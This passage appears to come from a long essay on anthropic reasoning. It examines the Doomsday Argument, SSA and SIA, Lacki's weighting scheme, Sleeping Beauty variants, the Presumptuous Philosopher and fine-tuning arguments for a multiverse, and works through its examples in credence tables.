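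If you are equally likely to have any rank, the probability of your actual rank is 1/10¹¹ given an early end and 1/10¹⁷ given a late one. The ratio of these likelihoods, the Bayes factor, favours an early end by a million to one. Your credence in an early end therefore rises from 1/2 to 0.999999. Even from a starting credence of 1/1000, it would rise to 0.999.

The same reasoning works for a range of totals. In a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which Gott retells, a traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wants to know how many trams the town has. Jeffreys makes the prior credence in a total of n proportional to 1/n, a common choice when you have no idea of the scale. The likelihood of seeing tram 100 is also 1/n if there are at least 100 trams, so the probability that the town has at least N trams is 100/N. If you treat the 109 billion births so far as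 the tram number, there is a 1 per cent chance that more than about 11 trillion people will ever live.

The factor of 1/N does all the work, as Lacki shows by changing what we know. Suppose we didn't know our birth rank, but knew how many births we were before or after the midpoint of human history. Any particular position would still have a probability of 1/N, so large totals would lose just as much credence. The most probable total in the Bayesian version is in fact the smallest one our rank allows, which would make us the last people ever born. Gott's interval excludes that possibility. (Neal's rule of conditioning on all your memories removes the factor of 1/N, while Brewer and colleagues keep it.)

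Lacki finds the results too strong to believe. When one of the theories predicts that our descendants will fill many galaxies, the Bayes factor can exceed 10⁴⁰. Suppose astronomers reported finding a galaxy-wide civilisation, and you thought there was a one in a billion chance that they had faked the data. The prior odds against such civilisations would be so extreme that you would have to conclude the astronomers were lying.

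### Does SSA lead to solipsism?

Lacki's main charge against SSA is that it makes solipsism almost certain. Solipsism is the view that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. Suppose you give it a credence of 10⁻⁹. If it is true, the one observer who exists is certain to have your experiences. If about 10¹¹ people have really lived, SSA gives a probability of only 10⁻¹¹ that a random one of them would be you. Your credence in solipsism should therefore become

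10⁻⁹ ÷ (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 0.99

The result is even worse if the reference class consists of observer-moments. Lacki assumes that a moment lasts 100 seconds and that the average life over all of history lasts ten years. With these figures, the odds that only your present moment exists grow by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷.

A defender of SSA could start with a smaller prior, such as 10⁻²⁰, which would give a posterior of only 10⁻⁹. Lacki calls such a tiny prior presumptuous, but his own prior of 10⁻⁹ was only a guess at a reasonable figure, and it's hard to see what could justify either prior.

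The defender could also choose a narrower reference class. If it contains only you at this instant, your experiences have probability 1 whether or not other people are conscious, so your credence in solipsism doesn't change. But the Doomsday Argument then fails too, because people of other birth ranks are no longer in the class. Intermediate classes don't help because, as Lacki points out, you get much the same result whether the class contains all vertebrates, all humans or only the humans alive now.

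Another option is for the reference class to include the people a solipsist imagines, so that solipsism also has 10¹¹ "observers". Lacki replies that we would then also have to count the real world's fictional characters and hallucinations. You might even be able to change the probabilities of past events by planning to imagine a populated galaxy.

The best reply is Lacki's own fine-graining, which divides solipsism into 10¹¹ versions, one for each person who might be the real one. Each version has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, and only one predicts your experiences, so your credence in solipsism returns to 10⁻⁹.

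As Lacki accepts, fine-graining doesn't block the Doomsday Argument as well, because every history with later ranks also has the earlier ones. The charge of solipsism is therefore a good objection to careless uses of SSA but doesn't refute the Doomsday Argument.

### Who could have been born when?

To apply WFG to birth ranks, you have to specify which people could have been born at each rank. Lacki considers four models:

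- **Indistinguishable Observers (IO).** All possible people are identical, so each theory has one microhypothesis. This is SB-B with ranks in place of days.
- **Unconstrained Observers (UO).** Any possible person could have been born at any rank.
- **Unconstrained Subset Ordering (USO).** Possible people come in groups, and everyone born at a given rank must come from the same group, but you don't know which group goes with which rank.
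- **Known Subset Ordering (KSO).** This is the same as USO, except that you know which group goes with each rank.

Suppose N people will ever live, there are M possible people, and each group contains m of them. Alice is a possible person who wonders whether she is the first human. Lacki's preprint counts the share of a theory's microhypotheses in which she exists, and the share in which she exists at rank 1. (The figures for UO assume that nobody is born twice. In KSO, Alice belongs to the group for rank 1.)

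| Model | Share in which Alice exists | Share in which Alice has rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IO | 1 | 1 |
| UO | N/M | 1/M |
| USO | N/M | 1/M |
| KSO | 1/m | 1/m |

The last column never depends on N. When Alice learns who she is and that she has rank 1, Short and Long lose the same share of their microhypotheses, so their relative credences don't change.

In UO and USO, Alice is more likely to exist if more people do. Under Lacki's naive rule, learning that she is Alice would therefore favour Long until she learned her rank. WFG removes this temporary shift. In a Long history, Alice occupies only one of the N ranks in each surviving microhypothesis, and the average also gives weight to the other ranks. Once she learns her rank, all the weight moves to that rank, and Short and Long remain equally probable.

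Lacki thinks KSO is closest to our situation. Your memories, upbringing and genes depend on a long chain of historical events, so nobody like you could have been born in the Stone Age or on a distant planet in the far future. You could only have existed at roughly your actual birth rank.

Leslie defends the Doomsday Argument by pointing out that it gives most people in history the right answer. If everyone predicted that the total number of humans would be less than 20 times their own rank, about 95 per cent of them would be right. Lacki replies that the people who would be wrong are the early ones in a Long history, and we want to know whether we are among them. Thomas's example supports this reply. Each of the two possible histories contains exactly one person with rank 70 billion. If that person predicts an early end in both histories, they are right in one and wrong in the other.

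### The insider and the visitor

An example in the appendix to Lacki's paper uses USO to compare a human with a visitor from another planet. This version names the possible people, with Ann alone in one group and Ben and Cara in the other. Only one human will ever live if Small is true, but if Large is true, two will, one from each group. Each theory has a credence of 1/2, and either group is equally likely to come first.

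Small therefore has three microhypotheses: only Ann (credence 1/4), only Ben (1/8), and only Cara (1/8). Large has four, with a credence of 1/8 each: Ann then Ben, Ann then Cara, Ben then Ann, and Cara then Ann.

Suppose you are one of these humans and you discover that you are Ann. The remaining entries in the column for rank 1 are 1/4 for Small and two of 1/8 for Large. The column for rank 2 has two more entries of 1/8 for Large. The columns add up to 1/2 and 1/4, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Small's average is 1/4. Large's is 2 × (2/3 × 1/8) + 2 × (1/3 × 1/8), which is also 1/4. If you then learn that you were born first, the second column drops out, leaving Large with two entries of 1/8 at full weight. Your credence in Small is 1/2 throughout.

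The visitor is certain to meet exactly one human, but doesn't know when they will arrive. If Large is true, they could arrive during either human's life, so each of its microhypotheses splits into two, each with a credence of 1/16. Meeting Ann leaves Small with 1/4 and Large with four of these sixteenths. Learning that Ann was born first rules out two of the four, because in those the human the visitor meets was born second. The visitor's credence in Small rises to (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3.

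| | Ann's credence in Small | Visitor's credence in Small |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After learning that the human is Ann | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After learning that Ann was born first | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The visitor's arrival is a physical event that could have happened at a different time, so we have to divide our credence in Large among the possible arrival times. No such event gave Ann her rank. If Large is true, one human observes rank 1 and another observes rank 2.

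### When can an outsider predict the end?

According to Lacki, even a visitor can use the Doomsday Argument only if they were bound to find humanity and could equally well have arrived at any point in its history. A visitor who searches the universe until they find a civilisation may meet both conditions.

The argument fails if the visitor might have come before humans evolved or after they died out. Suppose the visitor is equally likely to arrive in any of 1,000 periods, and humanity lasts for ten periods if Short is true and 100 if Long is true. Finding humans is ten times as likely given Long. But the probability of arriving in, say, humanity's third period is 1/1,000 on either theory. So a visitor who finds humans and then learns that this is humanity's third period has the same credence in Short as before arriving.

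Gott's rule also fails if the visitor chose when to come, as wedding guests do. The visitor also has to correct for any change in the size of the population they are sampling. When artefacts are multiplying exponentially, for example, most of those a visitor finds are new. Their ages are only a small part of their lifespans, so the rule predicts too short a future for them.

The visitor's conclusion may not be a good guide for us even when it is reasonable for them. If they are the only visitor who will ever come, their early arrival is evidence that our history will be short. But if many visitors will come over a long history, some will arrive early. Lacki adds that if many visitors are bound to come and we are meeting the first, our history is probably long, since otherwise the rest would have to fit into a short time.

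### What can we learn from having survived?

Proponents of the Doomsday Argument say that our birth rank is suspiciously low if humanity has a long future. But it could also seem suspiciously high if societies like ours usually end early. Perhaps almost all of them destroy themselves soon after inventing nuclear weapons, and we are a rare exception.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the way our existence hides evidence of past danger. Suppose a certain catastrophe strikes half of all planets like the Earth, and observers later evolve on only a tenth of the planets it strikes but on all the rest. Only one in eleven inhabited planets has the catastrophe in its past. Observers who went by their own planet's record would put the risk at about 9 per cent when it was really 50 per cent. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007)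 uses a similar toy model to argue that we tend to underestimate such risks. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* raises the same problem about fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Our survival so far is little reassurance, because no observer could find that their own species had already died out.

WFG treats your first observation of your rank differently from later survival. In Lacki's example, every world has one human if Small is true and two if Large is true. Under a third theory, Intermediate, each world has an independent 1/2 chance of having a second human. Each theory starts with a credence of 1/3.

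Suppose you find that you are the second human in your world and have no earlier credences to build on. This observation rules out Small. Any microhypothesis in which at least one world has a second human keeps all its credence, because you could be that person. If there are n worlds, the likelihood of your observation under Intermediate is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose you are the first human in your world and you live to see the second one born. You already know your rank, so you can't shift the weights to whichever worlds survive. If Intermediate is true, you had a 1/2 chance of seeing the second birth, however many worlds there are.

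| | Credence in Intermediate | Credence in Large |
|---|---|---|
| Second human, one world | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second human, two worlds | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Second human, very many worlds | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First human who sees the second, any number of worlds | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In a large universe, your first observation can't count against a theory on which societies like ours rarely last, though our survival after that can. Lacki imagines that our civilisation collapses and loses its records, and that the descendants of a few thousand survivors evolve into a new intelligent species. These descendants shouldn't conclude that humanity was always likely to survive, since they wouldn't exist if it hadn't.

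The difficulty is deciding when the observing starts. The second human could adopt the first one's credences and continue from there, and would then give Intermediate 1/3 even in a vast universe. Lacki suggests several starting points for us, from the beginning of humanity to the invention of the Doomsday Argument, and leaves the question open. The choice matters because our observing must start before the decades since 1945 for them to be evidence that nuclear weapons rarely end civilisations.

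### Is the result built in?

WFG blocks the Doomsday Argument as soon as you fill in the table. Lacki's usual method gives a microhypothesis the same entry at every location it contains, so the average of those entries equals each of them, whatever the weights. When you learn your rank, you are left with one of these equal entries, so your credence in Short doesn't change.

The table can produce a Doomsday shift, but only with unequal entries. In SB-B, Short could have an entry of 2 on Monday, and Long could have entries of 1 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday. (Only the proportions matter.) With each day weighted 1/2, Long's average is also 2, so the theories start with equal credences. Learning that it is Monday leaves Short with 2 and Long with 1, which gives Short a credence of 2/3. But these entries also imply that in a Long run, today is three times as likely to be Tuesday as Monday. A Doomsday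 proponent wouldn't accept that, because the Doomsday Argument treats every location as equally likely.

A Doomsday proponent would therefore reject the table, as a follower of David Lewis would for Sleeping Beauty, and say that Short and Long should get equal credence only from someone who doesn't know their rank. Lacki defends giving them equal credence at each known location by arguing that our beliefs about alien life shouldn't depend on whether astronomers worked out the Earth's location before or after they first asked the question.

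This argument doesn't settle the matter, because ordinary conditionalization doesn't depend on the order of discovery either. Someone who uses SSA with a fixed reference class reaches the same credence in Short whichever fact they learn first, and can say that a person who has always known their rank should favour Short from the start. WFG is a consistent way to reason for someone who rejects that claim, but it gives a Doomsday proponent little reason to do so.

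### Cancelling the shift with SIA

The most common reply to the Doomsday Argument, which Dennis Dieks and Ken Olum, among others, have defended, is to keep ordinary conditionalization and add SIA. In Thomas's example, SIA favours a late end by a factor of a million, which cancels the Bayes factor from your rank and returns your credence to 1/2. The drawback is that SIA leads to extreme confidence in other cases, such as the Presumptuous Philosopher's.

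Gott discusses a similar reply to Jeffreys's tram problem. Suppose you see tram 100 in your home town. More people come from large towns, so you should perhaps multiply the prior for a town with n trams by n, which would cancel the 1/n likelihood of seeing that tram. Gott accepts this if your prior comes from data about real towns, but not if it is the vague prior of 1/n. The cancellation would leave that vague prior unchanged above 100, where its sum is infinite, so it couldn't yield a prediction. This is a reason to want a better prior, but it doesn't show that the cancellation is a mistake.

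*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) puts the annual risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent and argues that favouring populous universes can't block the Doomsday Argument once we consider the different ways observers could be spread through space. Suppose one universe contains a million societies of 10¹¹ people and another contains a single society of 10¹⁷. The total populations are equal, so SIA favours neither. But a million people in the first universe have rank 70 billion within their own society, and only one person in the second does, so having that rank strongly favours short-lived societies, and SIA doesn't cancel the effect.

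### Thomas's answer from objective chance

Thomas reaches SIA's answer to the Doomsday Argument without assuming that your existence is evidence. He starts from David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that credences should normally match known chances. It is hard to say when this rule applies to someone who may not know who or where they are.

Thomas says that it applies when your evidence picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world that you haven't ruled out. "I am the 70 billionth person" does this, if we ignore differences in lifespan. The chance of an early end is 1/2, so your credence in it should be 1/2 *after* you learn your rank. If you update in the ordinary way, then before learning your rank you must have been a million times more confident in a late end than in an early one. Thomas admits that this is "ridiculously" confident, but says that a person who had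 no idea who or when they were would be in a ridiculous position anyway. The same principle makes him a thirder about Sleeping Beauty.

He has two objections to the usual case for SIA. First, the case often relies on a story in which a random process picks the people who exist from a stock of possible people, and we have no reason to believe that story. Second, you can arguably know that you exist without any evidence, in which case your existence can't support one theory over another.

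Thomas's principle requires known chances, and there may be none when we compare scientific theories. In that case, he says, whether the Doomsday Argument works depends on what we mean by calling two theories "equally likely". It works, unless SIA cancels it, if we mean equally likely for someone who knows nothing about their own location, but not if we mean equally likely for someone who already knows their location. Real estimates of extinction risk seem to be of the second kind, because people base them on what they know about wars, diseases and asteroids, and they already know which century they live in. This is a better defence of Lacki's equal entries than Lacki's own argument about the order of discoveries.

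The two views still differ about someone who doesn't know their rank. Thomas thinks this person should be almost certain of a late end, whereas Lacki thinks they should stay at 1/2 and give up ordinary conditionalization. The views can also differ after the rank is known, if a universe contains several societies. In each row of the table below, a fair coin toss determines which of two universes exists, and you learn only that you have rank 70 billion within your society.

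| If heads | If tails | Credence in heads: SSA alone | Credence in heads: SSA with SIA, or Thomas | Credence in heads: WFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One society of 10¹¹ people | One society of 10¹⁷ people | 0.999999 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A million societies of 10¹¹ | One society of 10¹⁷ | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 1/2 |
| One society of 10¹¹ | A million duplicate societies of 10¹¹ | 1/2 | 0.000001 | 1/2 |

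WFG's answer in the second row is harder to accept than its answer in the first, because the two universes have equal populations and a rank like yours is a million times more common in one of them. The answer also depends on treating a rank within a society as a location. If the locations were instead places in the universe, and the rank of the person at each place were an unknown physical fact, WFG would agree with SSA.

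The third row is Thomas's own example of a problem for his view. If exact duplicates of you might exist, your evidence no longer picks out one person in each world, and you should strongly favour universes with many copies of you. He accepts this conclusion and adds that your credence that an ordinary coin will land heads should still be 1/2, as long as the expected number of your duplicates doesn't depend on the toss.

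## Does the weighting avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion?

In Thomas's last case, a coin toss determines how many copies of you exist, and you should strongly favour the universe with more of them. The Presumptuous Philosopher reaches a similar conclusion about rival theories of physics, with no coin toss involved, and many people find his conclusion much harder to accept.

### A trillion to one

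In Bostrom's telling, theory T1 implies that the universe contains 10²⁴ observers, and theory T2 implies 10³⁶. The physical evidence favours neither, so each starts with a credence of 1/2. Under SIA, your credence in T1 falls to about 10⁻¹².

The philosopher should stay confident even after the physicists run their experiment. Suppose the experiment gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and the result favours T1. That improves the odds on T1 by a factor of about a million, which still leaves T2 a million times more likely, so the philosopher should conclude that the equipment failed. Lacki imagines an immortal sleeper whose Long run would last a trillion days, and asks whether a follower of SIA could ever believe researchers who announced that the coin had landed heads.

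SIA's defenders, including Ken Olum, start from the seemingly harmless idea that the more observers there are, the more likely it was that you would be one of them. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) call this idea fairly natural. They dislike its consequences, but they don't think their dislike settles the matter.

SSA alone leaves T1 and T2 at 1/2 if nothing you know distinguishes you from T2's additional observers. But suppose those observers all live in galaxy-wide civilizations, while everyone else lives on a single planet, as we do. If everybody belongs to the reference class, living on a single planet has probability 1 given T1 and 10⁻¹² given T2, so you should favour T1 by a trillion to one. Lacki credits Olum with this "Cosmic Doomsday" argument and considers such reasoning just as presumptuous as the philosopher's, because it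 also makes you extremely certain about distant places nobody has observed.

The Doomsday Argument works the same way. In an example from Isaacs and colleagues, SSA makes you confident that a doomsday device will go off, even though you know the chance is one in a million, because vastly more people would live if it failed.

SIA would cancel both of these shifts, so each rule is presumptuous where the other is moderate. The table gives your credence in T1.

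| T2's additional observers | SSA alone | SSA with SIA | WFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be you, for all you know | 1/2 | 10⁻¹² | 1/2 |
| Live where you know you don't | 1 − 10⁻¹² | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Adding up a row or averaging it

To derive the last column of that table, suppose T1 contains n places you might occupy and T2 contains N, including all those in T1. WFG gives each theory its full credence of 1/2 at every place the theory contains.

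1. The n columns that both theories share each add up to 1. The other N − n columns each add up to 1/2. The whole table therefore adds up to (N + n)/2.
2. Each shared place has a weight of 2/(N + n), and each of the others has a weight of 1/(N + n).
3. T2 contains every place, so its weights add up to 1. All its entries are 1/2, so its average is 1/2.
4. T1's weighted sum is n × 2/(N + n) × 1/2 = n/(N + n). Its places have a total weight of 2n/(N + n), and dividing by this gives 1/2.

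If one theory has one place and the other has two, this is the calculation for SB-B. The next table shows how changing the last step affects your credence in the larger theory. Adding up each row without weights gives the same credence as SIA.

| N ÷ n | Add up each row | Weight, but don't divide | WFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1/2 |
| A trillion | 1 − 10⁻¹² | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1/2 |

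The division leaves T2 with whatever credence it started with, however large its population. The philosopher would otherwise be almost as confident in T2 as before.

Neutrality is an assumption at this stage. Lacki justifies the division by pointing out that the set of observers you might be differs between theories, and that the division removes the indication effect. Someone who accepts SIA wants to keep that effect, and could add up the rows instead.

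The weights also reproduce the philosopher's confidence. Suppose a Long run lasts four days. Monday's weight is 2/5, and Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday have 1/5 each. You would then be 60 per cent confident that it is Tuesday or later, which is possible only in a Long run, but only 50 per cent confident that the run is Long. For T1 and T2, nearly all the weight falls on places that exist only if T2 is true.

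This is the conflict between reading the table by rows and reading it by columns. One way to avoid it here is to give each theory its own set of weights, as Lacki did in the 2021 preprint. Each of T1's places then has weight 1/n and each of T2's has weight 1/N, so neither set favours T2. The published paper mentions this version but calls it ad hoc, partly because it requires deciding what counts as a single theory.

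### Being picked and being somewhere

WFG sometimes favours the theory with more observers. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's waking favours a Long run if she existed beforehand, but not if the researchers create each person on the day.

Lacki explains the difference using the physicist Robert Garisto's distinction between cases where an outcome is "Picked" and cases where the outcomes are only different places where one can "Be". An Alice who existed on Sunday is picked, whereas one created on the day is only in one of those places.

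The difference is clearer with larger numbers. Suppose 10³⁶ people go to sleep on Sunday. If T1 is true, the researchers pick 10²⁴ of them at random and wake them on Monday, and if T2 is true, they wake everyone. If you wake on Monday, you should favour T2 by a trillion to one, because your waking had a probability of 10⁻¹² given T1 and 1 given T2. That isn't presumptuous, because you could have slept through Monday. Followers of SIA reason the same way about coming into existence.

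Thomas has an example that helps to resist this comparison. Suzy is about to toss a fair coin and decides to call whichever side lands face up "Topper". If the coin lands heads, Topper is heads, which had only a 1/2 chance of coming up. Yet Suzy was already certain that Topper would come up, so she learns nothing when it does. Likewise, your existence might have had a very low physical chance without being evidence for anything.

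Garisto also separates cases in which all the candidate populations exist, such as SB-A, from cases in which only one does, such as SB-B. According to Lacki, Garisto gives extra weight to the larger population only when both exist. T1 and T2 are rival theories, so each would start at 1/2 on this view too.

The distinction between being picked and being somewhere is less clear than these examples suggest. Suppose that on Sunday Alice and Bob have fully formed bodies and brains but have never been conscious. The researchers choose which of them to wake first, as they would with two sleepers. But neither has made any observations, so WFG seems to treat them as people created on the day they wake, which would make Alice's credence in a Long run 1/2. If she had been conscious for a minute on Sunday and remembered it, her credence should be 2/3. It is hard to see why that minute should matter so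 much. Under SIA her credence is 2/3 either way.

### The argument from known chances

Although Thomas rejects the usual arguments for SIA, he derives a similar rule, called Proportionality, from the link between credences and known chances. Let F and G be descriptions that might fit you, such as "awake after heads" and "awake". Then

credence that you are F, given that you are G = expected number of cases of F and G together ÷ expected number of cases of G

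A case is a person at a time, and you calculate the expected numbers of cases from the known chances. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the expected number of wakings is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2, and the expected number of wakings that follow heads is 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads should therefore be (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. If a fair coin had decided between T1 and T2, your credence in T1 should be about 10⁻¹².

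Proportionality counts only people with your evidence, whereas SIA, in its usual form, counts all observers. Proportionality also requires known chances, and no chance process determined which of the philosopher's theories is true, so the rule doesn't directly support his conclusion.

Thomas argues for 1/3 much as Elga did, but without assuming that Monday and Tuesday are equally credible given tails. He supposes instead that Beauty learns this is her last waking, so it is Monday if the coin landed heads and Tuesday if it landed tails. This leaves one possible waking for each outcome, as does learning that it is Monday. By Thomas's version of the Principal Principle, her credence in heads should be 1/2 after learning either fact. Before learning either, she should therefore find heads-and-Monday as credible as tails-and-Monday and as credible as tails-and-Tuesday, so each gets credence 1/3.

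A defender of WFG can reject this argument because it relies on ordinary conditionalization, but WFG still has a problem when you learn that this is your last waking. Suppose that in SB-B the researchers tell you that this is the last day of the run. Short keeps its Monday entry of 1/2. Long keeps its Tuesday entry of 1/2, but its Monday entry becomes 0. The two columns now have equal weights. Short's average is 1/2 after the division, while Long's is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Your credence in a Short run therefore rises to 2/3, although it would have stayed at 1/2 if you had learned that this was the first day.

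The asymmetry comes from how you label the columns. If you number the days backwards, one column stands for the last day of a run and the other for the day before it. Then hearing that this is the last day leaves Short at 1/2, and hearing that it is the first day raises Short to 2/3. This is awkward for Lacki, who compares indexical facts to coordinates because the choice of coordinates shouldn't affect our conclusions about physics.

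The preprint's version, which gives each theory its own weights, doesn't have this problem. When you hear that this is the last day, all of Long's weight moves to Tuesday. Long's average is then 1/2, the same as Short's, and the labels make no difference. The preprint's version therefore gives the credence of 1/2 that Thomas requires after either piece of news, whereas the published formula gives it after only one.

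### Does ordinary experience favour a larger universe?

A theory with more observers has more chances to produce somebody with exactly your experiences. In an example from Isaacs and colleagues, you have a credence of one in a million that there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes, and otherwise you think there is one. You then read a 410-page book of random letters. It is almost 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable that somebody reads exactly that text if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes than if there is one. If your evidence is only that somebody reads it, you should become almost certain that there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes. Reading a history of the Napoleonic wars or paying close attention to a sandwich would have nearly the same effect.

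Meacham's compartmentalized rule leads to this result because it updates credences about physical theories only on the fact that somebody has your evidence. SIA also overwhelmingly favours the many universes. SSA need not, since a larger universe also contains more people reading something else.

A smaller example from Isaacs and colleagues shows that WFG also avoids the result. There is either one person in a room or two people in separate rooms, each with probability 1/2. Each person tosses a fair coin and looks at it. Under the compartmentalized rule, your credence that you are alone falls from 1/2 to 2/5 whichever way your coin lands.

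In WFG, the theory with one person has two microhypotheses (heads or tails), with a credence of 1/4 each. The theory with two people has four, with 1/8 each. Suppose your coin lands heads.

| Microhypothesis | First room | Second room | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person: heads | 1/4 | none | 1/4 |
| Two people: heads, heads | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Two people: heads, tails | 1/8 | 0 | 1/12 |
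| Two people: tails, heads | 0 | 1/8 | 1/24 |

The first column adds up to 1/2 and the second to 1/4, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The three averages for two people add up to 1/4, which equals the average for one person, so your credence that you are alone stays at 1/2.

The starting credences of 1/2 were an assumption, but the finding that the toss leaves them unchanged is a result. Each theory loses half its credence in every column where it has any, because everyone's coin had the same chance of landing heads. For the same reason, the random book would not change the credences if every location has a reader and each reader was equally likely to find that text. WFG therefore has an answer to the argument that any detailed experience favours a larger universe.

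### Life in our own universe

The answer doesn't extend to theories on which a location might have had no observers. Many physicists think that a universe with laws like ours was very unlikely to permit life, and some take the existence of life as evidence for a multiverse, a very large collection of universes.

The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that this is like seeing a double six and concluding that the dice have probably been rolled many times. Earlier rolls don't make a double six on *this* roll any more likely. Roger White developed the objection, arguing that other universes don't make it more likely that *this* one permits life.

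Isaacs and colleagues reply by imagining universes with labels stamped on the outside, where the inhabitants can't see them. The chance that Universe One has life is the same no matter how many universes there are. But "this universe" means whichever universe you are in, and you don't know that it is Universe One.

To see how the rules differ, suppose there is either one universe or a million, and you start with a credence of 1/2 in each possibility. Each universe has an independent 1/1,000 chance of containing life, and any universe with life contains exactly one observer. You find that you exist. Later you learn that you are in Universe One.

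| Rule | Odds on a million universes when you find that you exist | Odds after you learn that you are in Universe One |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized rule | 1,000 to 1 | Even |
| SSA alone | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| SSA with SIA | 1,000,000 to 1 | Even |
| WFG | 1,000 to 1 | Even |

If there is only one universe, you have to discard the microhypotheses in which it is lifeless, which account for 99.9 per cent of the theory's credence. With a million universes, it is almost certain that at least one has life, so the million-universe theory loses almost no credence. WFG would agree with White if we knew that ours was Universe One, because life in Universe One is equally probable on both theories, but we don't know which universe is ours.

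Under all three rules that Isaacs and colleagues examine in detail, fine-tuned life in our own universe is evidence for a multiverse. They also prove two theorems that extend this conclusion, in a simplified setting, to any updating rule that meets certain conditions. Applying the WFG formula directly gives the same result, though a change Lacki suggests for a variant called SB-D might alter that result.

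This preference is more limited than the philosopher's. Under SIA, a trillion universes would raise the odds to a trillion to one. In WFG the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1, because a million universes already make it almost certain that somebody exists. The existence of life somewhere is a physical fact, which Lacki always allowed to count as evidence, but once that is almost certain, more observers give a theory no further support.

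## Where does the weighting give wrong or arbitrary answers?

Lacki himself points out most of the known problems with WFG, because hardly anyone else has discussed it in print and no one seems to have published a detailed criticism. *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to writing on the philosophy of astrophysics, summarises the preprint in two sentences without assessing it. Some of the problems concern special cases, but others affect how WFG would test any theory of a large universe.

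### A Short run on an unknown day

In SB-D, the researchers carry out either a Short run or a Long run. In a Long run, they wake you on both Monday and Tuesday, as usual. In a Short run, they wake you on only one of those days, and you don't know which.

Lacki compares this to eighteenth-century astronomy, when people already debated whether other worlds had inhabitants but didn't know whether the Earth was near the centre of the Milky Way or its edge. They could have wondered whether intelligent life arises only in a galaxy's disc, only in its central bulge, or in both.

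If Short and Long start with a credence of 1/2 each, the table has three microhypotheses:

| Microhypothesis | Monday entry | Tuesday entry | Credence on waking | After "it is Monday" | After "it is Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, on Monday | 1/4 | none | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Short, on Tuesday | none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Long | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When you learn that it is Monday, you rule out a Short run on Tuesday, which held half of Short's credence. Long loses its Tuesday entry, but the weight moves to Monday, so Long keeps its full 1/2. Your credence in a Long run therefore rises to 2/3. The same happens if you learn that it is Tuesday, so you could have predicted the rise before learning the day. This is the indication effect, which WFG was supposed to remove.

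An outsider who asks "Is the participant awake on Monday?" and hears "yes" should raise their credence in a Long run to 2/3, because the answer might have been "no". The participant was bound to be awake on whichever day they asked about, so Lacki thinks they shouldn't reason the same way.

SSA avoids this problem because it divides Long's credence between the two days and leaves Long at 1/2 throughout. Lacki says that SIA also keeps the two lengths equal. In its usual form, however, SIA doubles the weight of a Long run because the run contains two wakings. Your credence in Long is then 2/3 both before and after you learn the day, which may be wrong but avoids a predictable change.

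### Virtual observers

Lacki's proposed repair first changes the entries. If you know that it is Monday, you are in the same position in SB-D as in SB-B, so you should find Short and Long equally likely. Each Short microhypothesis therefore gets an entry of 1/2 on the day it wakes you. This isn't enough, because your credence in Short would start at 2/3 and fall to 1/2 whichever day you learned it was.

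He then adds a "virtual observer" to each Short microhypothesis on the day you would sleep through. Its entry is 0, but the average now includes that day. A Short run on Monday gets 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, and so does a Short run on Tuesday, so together they equal Long's 1/2. When you learn that it is Monday, all the weight moves to Monday, where Short and Long each have an entry of 1/2, so they remain equal.

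The difficulty is knowing when to add virtual observers. In SB-C, you wake on one unknown day if the run is Long, and everyone agrees that hearing "Monday" should raise your credence in Short from 1/2 to 2/3. If you added virtual observers to the Long microhypotheses there, your credence would stay at 1/2 and you would lose a valid inference. Lacki says that the right placement depends on the symmetry of the problem, and that the rules for placing them still have to come from a full theory.

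He illustrates the gap with an experiment that has three possible runs. Short wakes you on Monday, Long wakes you on both days, and Intermediate wakes you on one day chosen at random. You learn that it is Monday, and then the researchers rule out one kind of run. The two that remain should have the same odds as in the corresponding simpler experiment:

| Runs still possible | Same as | Odds you should have on Monday |
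|---|---|---|
| Short and Long | SB-B | 1 to 1 |
| Intermediate and Long | SB-D | 1 to 1 |
| Short and Intermediate | SB-C | 2 to 1 |

No set of Monday entries can satisfy all three rows, because if Short and Intermediate both equal Long, Short can't be twice Intermediate. Lacki can get the right answers only by using two Monday columns, one for comparing Short with Intermediate and one for comparing Long with Intermediate. He admits this is contrived, but says the experiment may be too.

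Suppose that ruling out one kind of run shouldn't change the odds between the other two. Then anyone who accepts the usual answer to SB-C and agrees with Lacki about SB-B must give Long twice the credence of Intermediate on Monday. SSA avoids the conflict because it gives a different answer from Lacki's in SB-B, and SIA avoids it because it gives Long a credence of 2/3 in SB-D.

The placement of virtual observers can also change what WFG implies about cosmology. Without them, your existence favours a million universes over one by 1,000 to 1 if each universe has a 1/1,000 chance of containing an observer. If you add a virtual observer to every lifeless universe, the average for a million universes includes the lifeless ones, and the odds become even. WFG would then imply, as Roger White argues, that life in our universe is no evidence for others. It isn't clear which calculation Lacki's principle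 supports.

### How widely should theories share weights?

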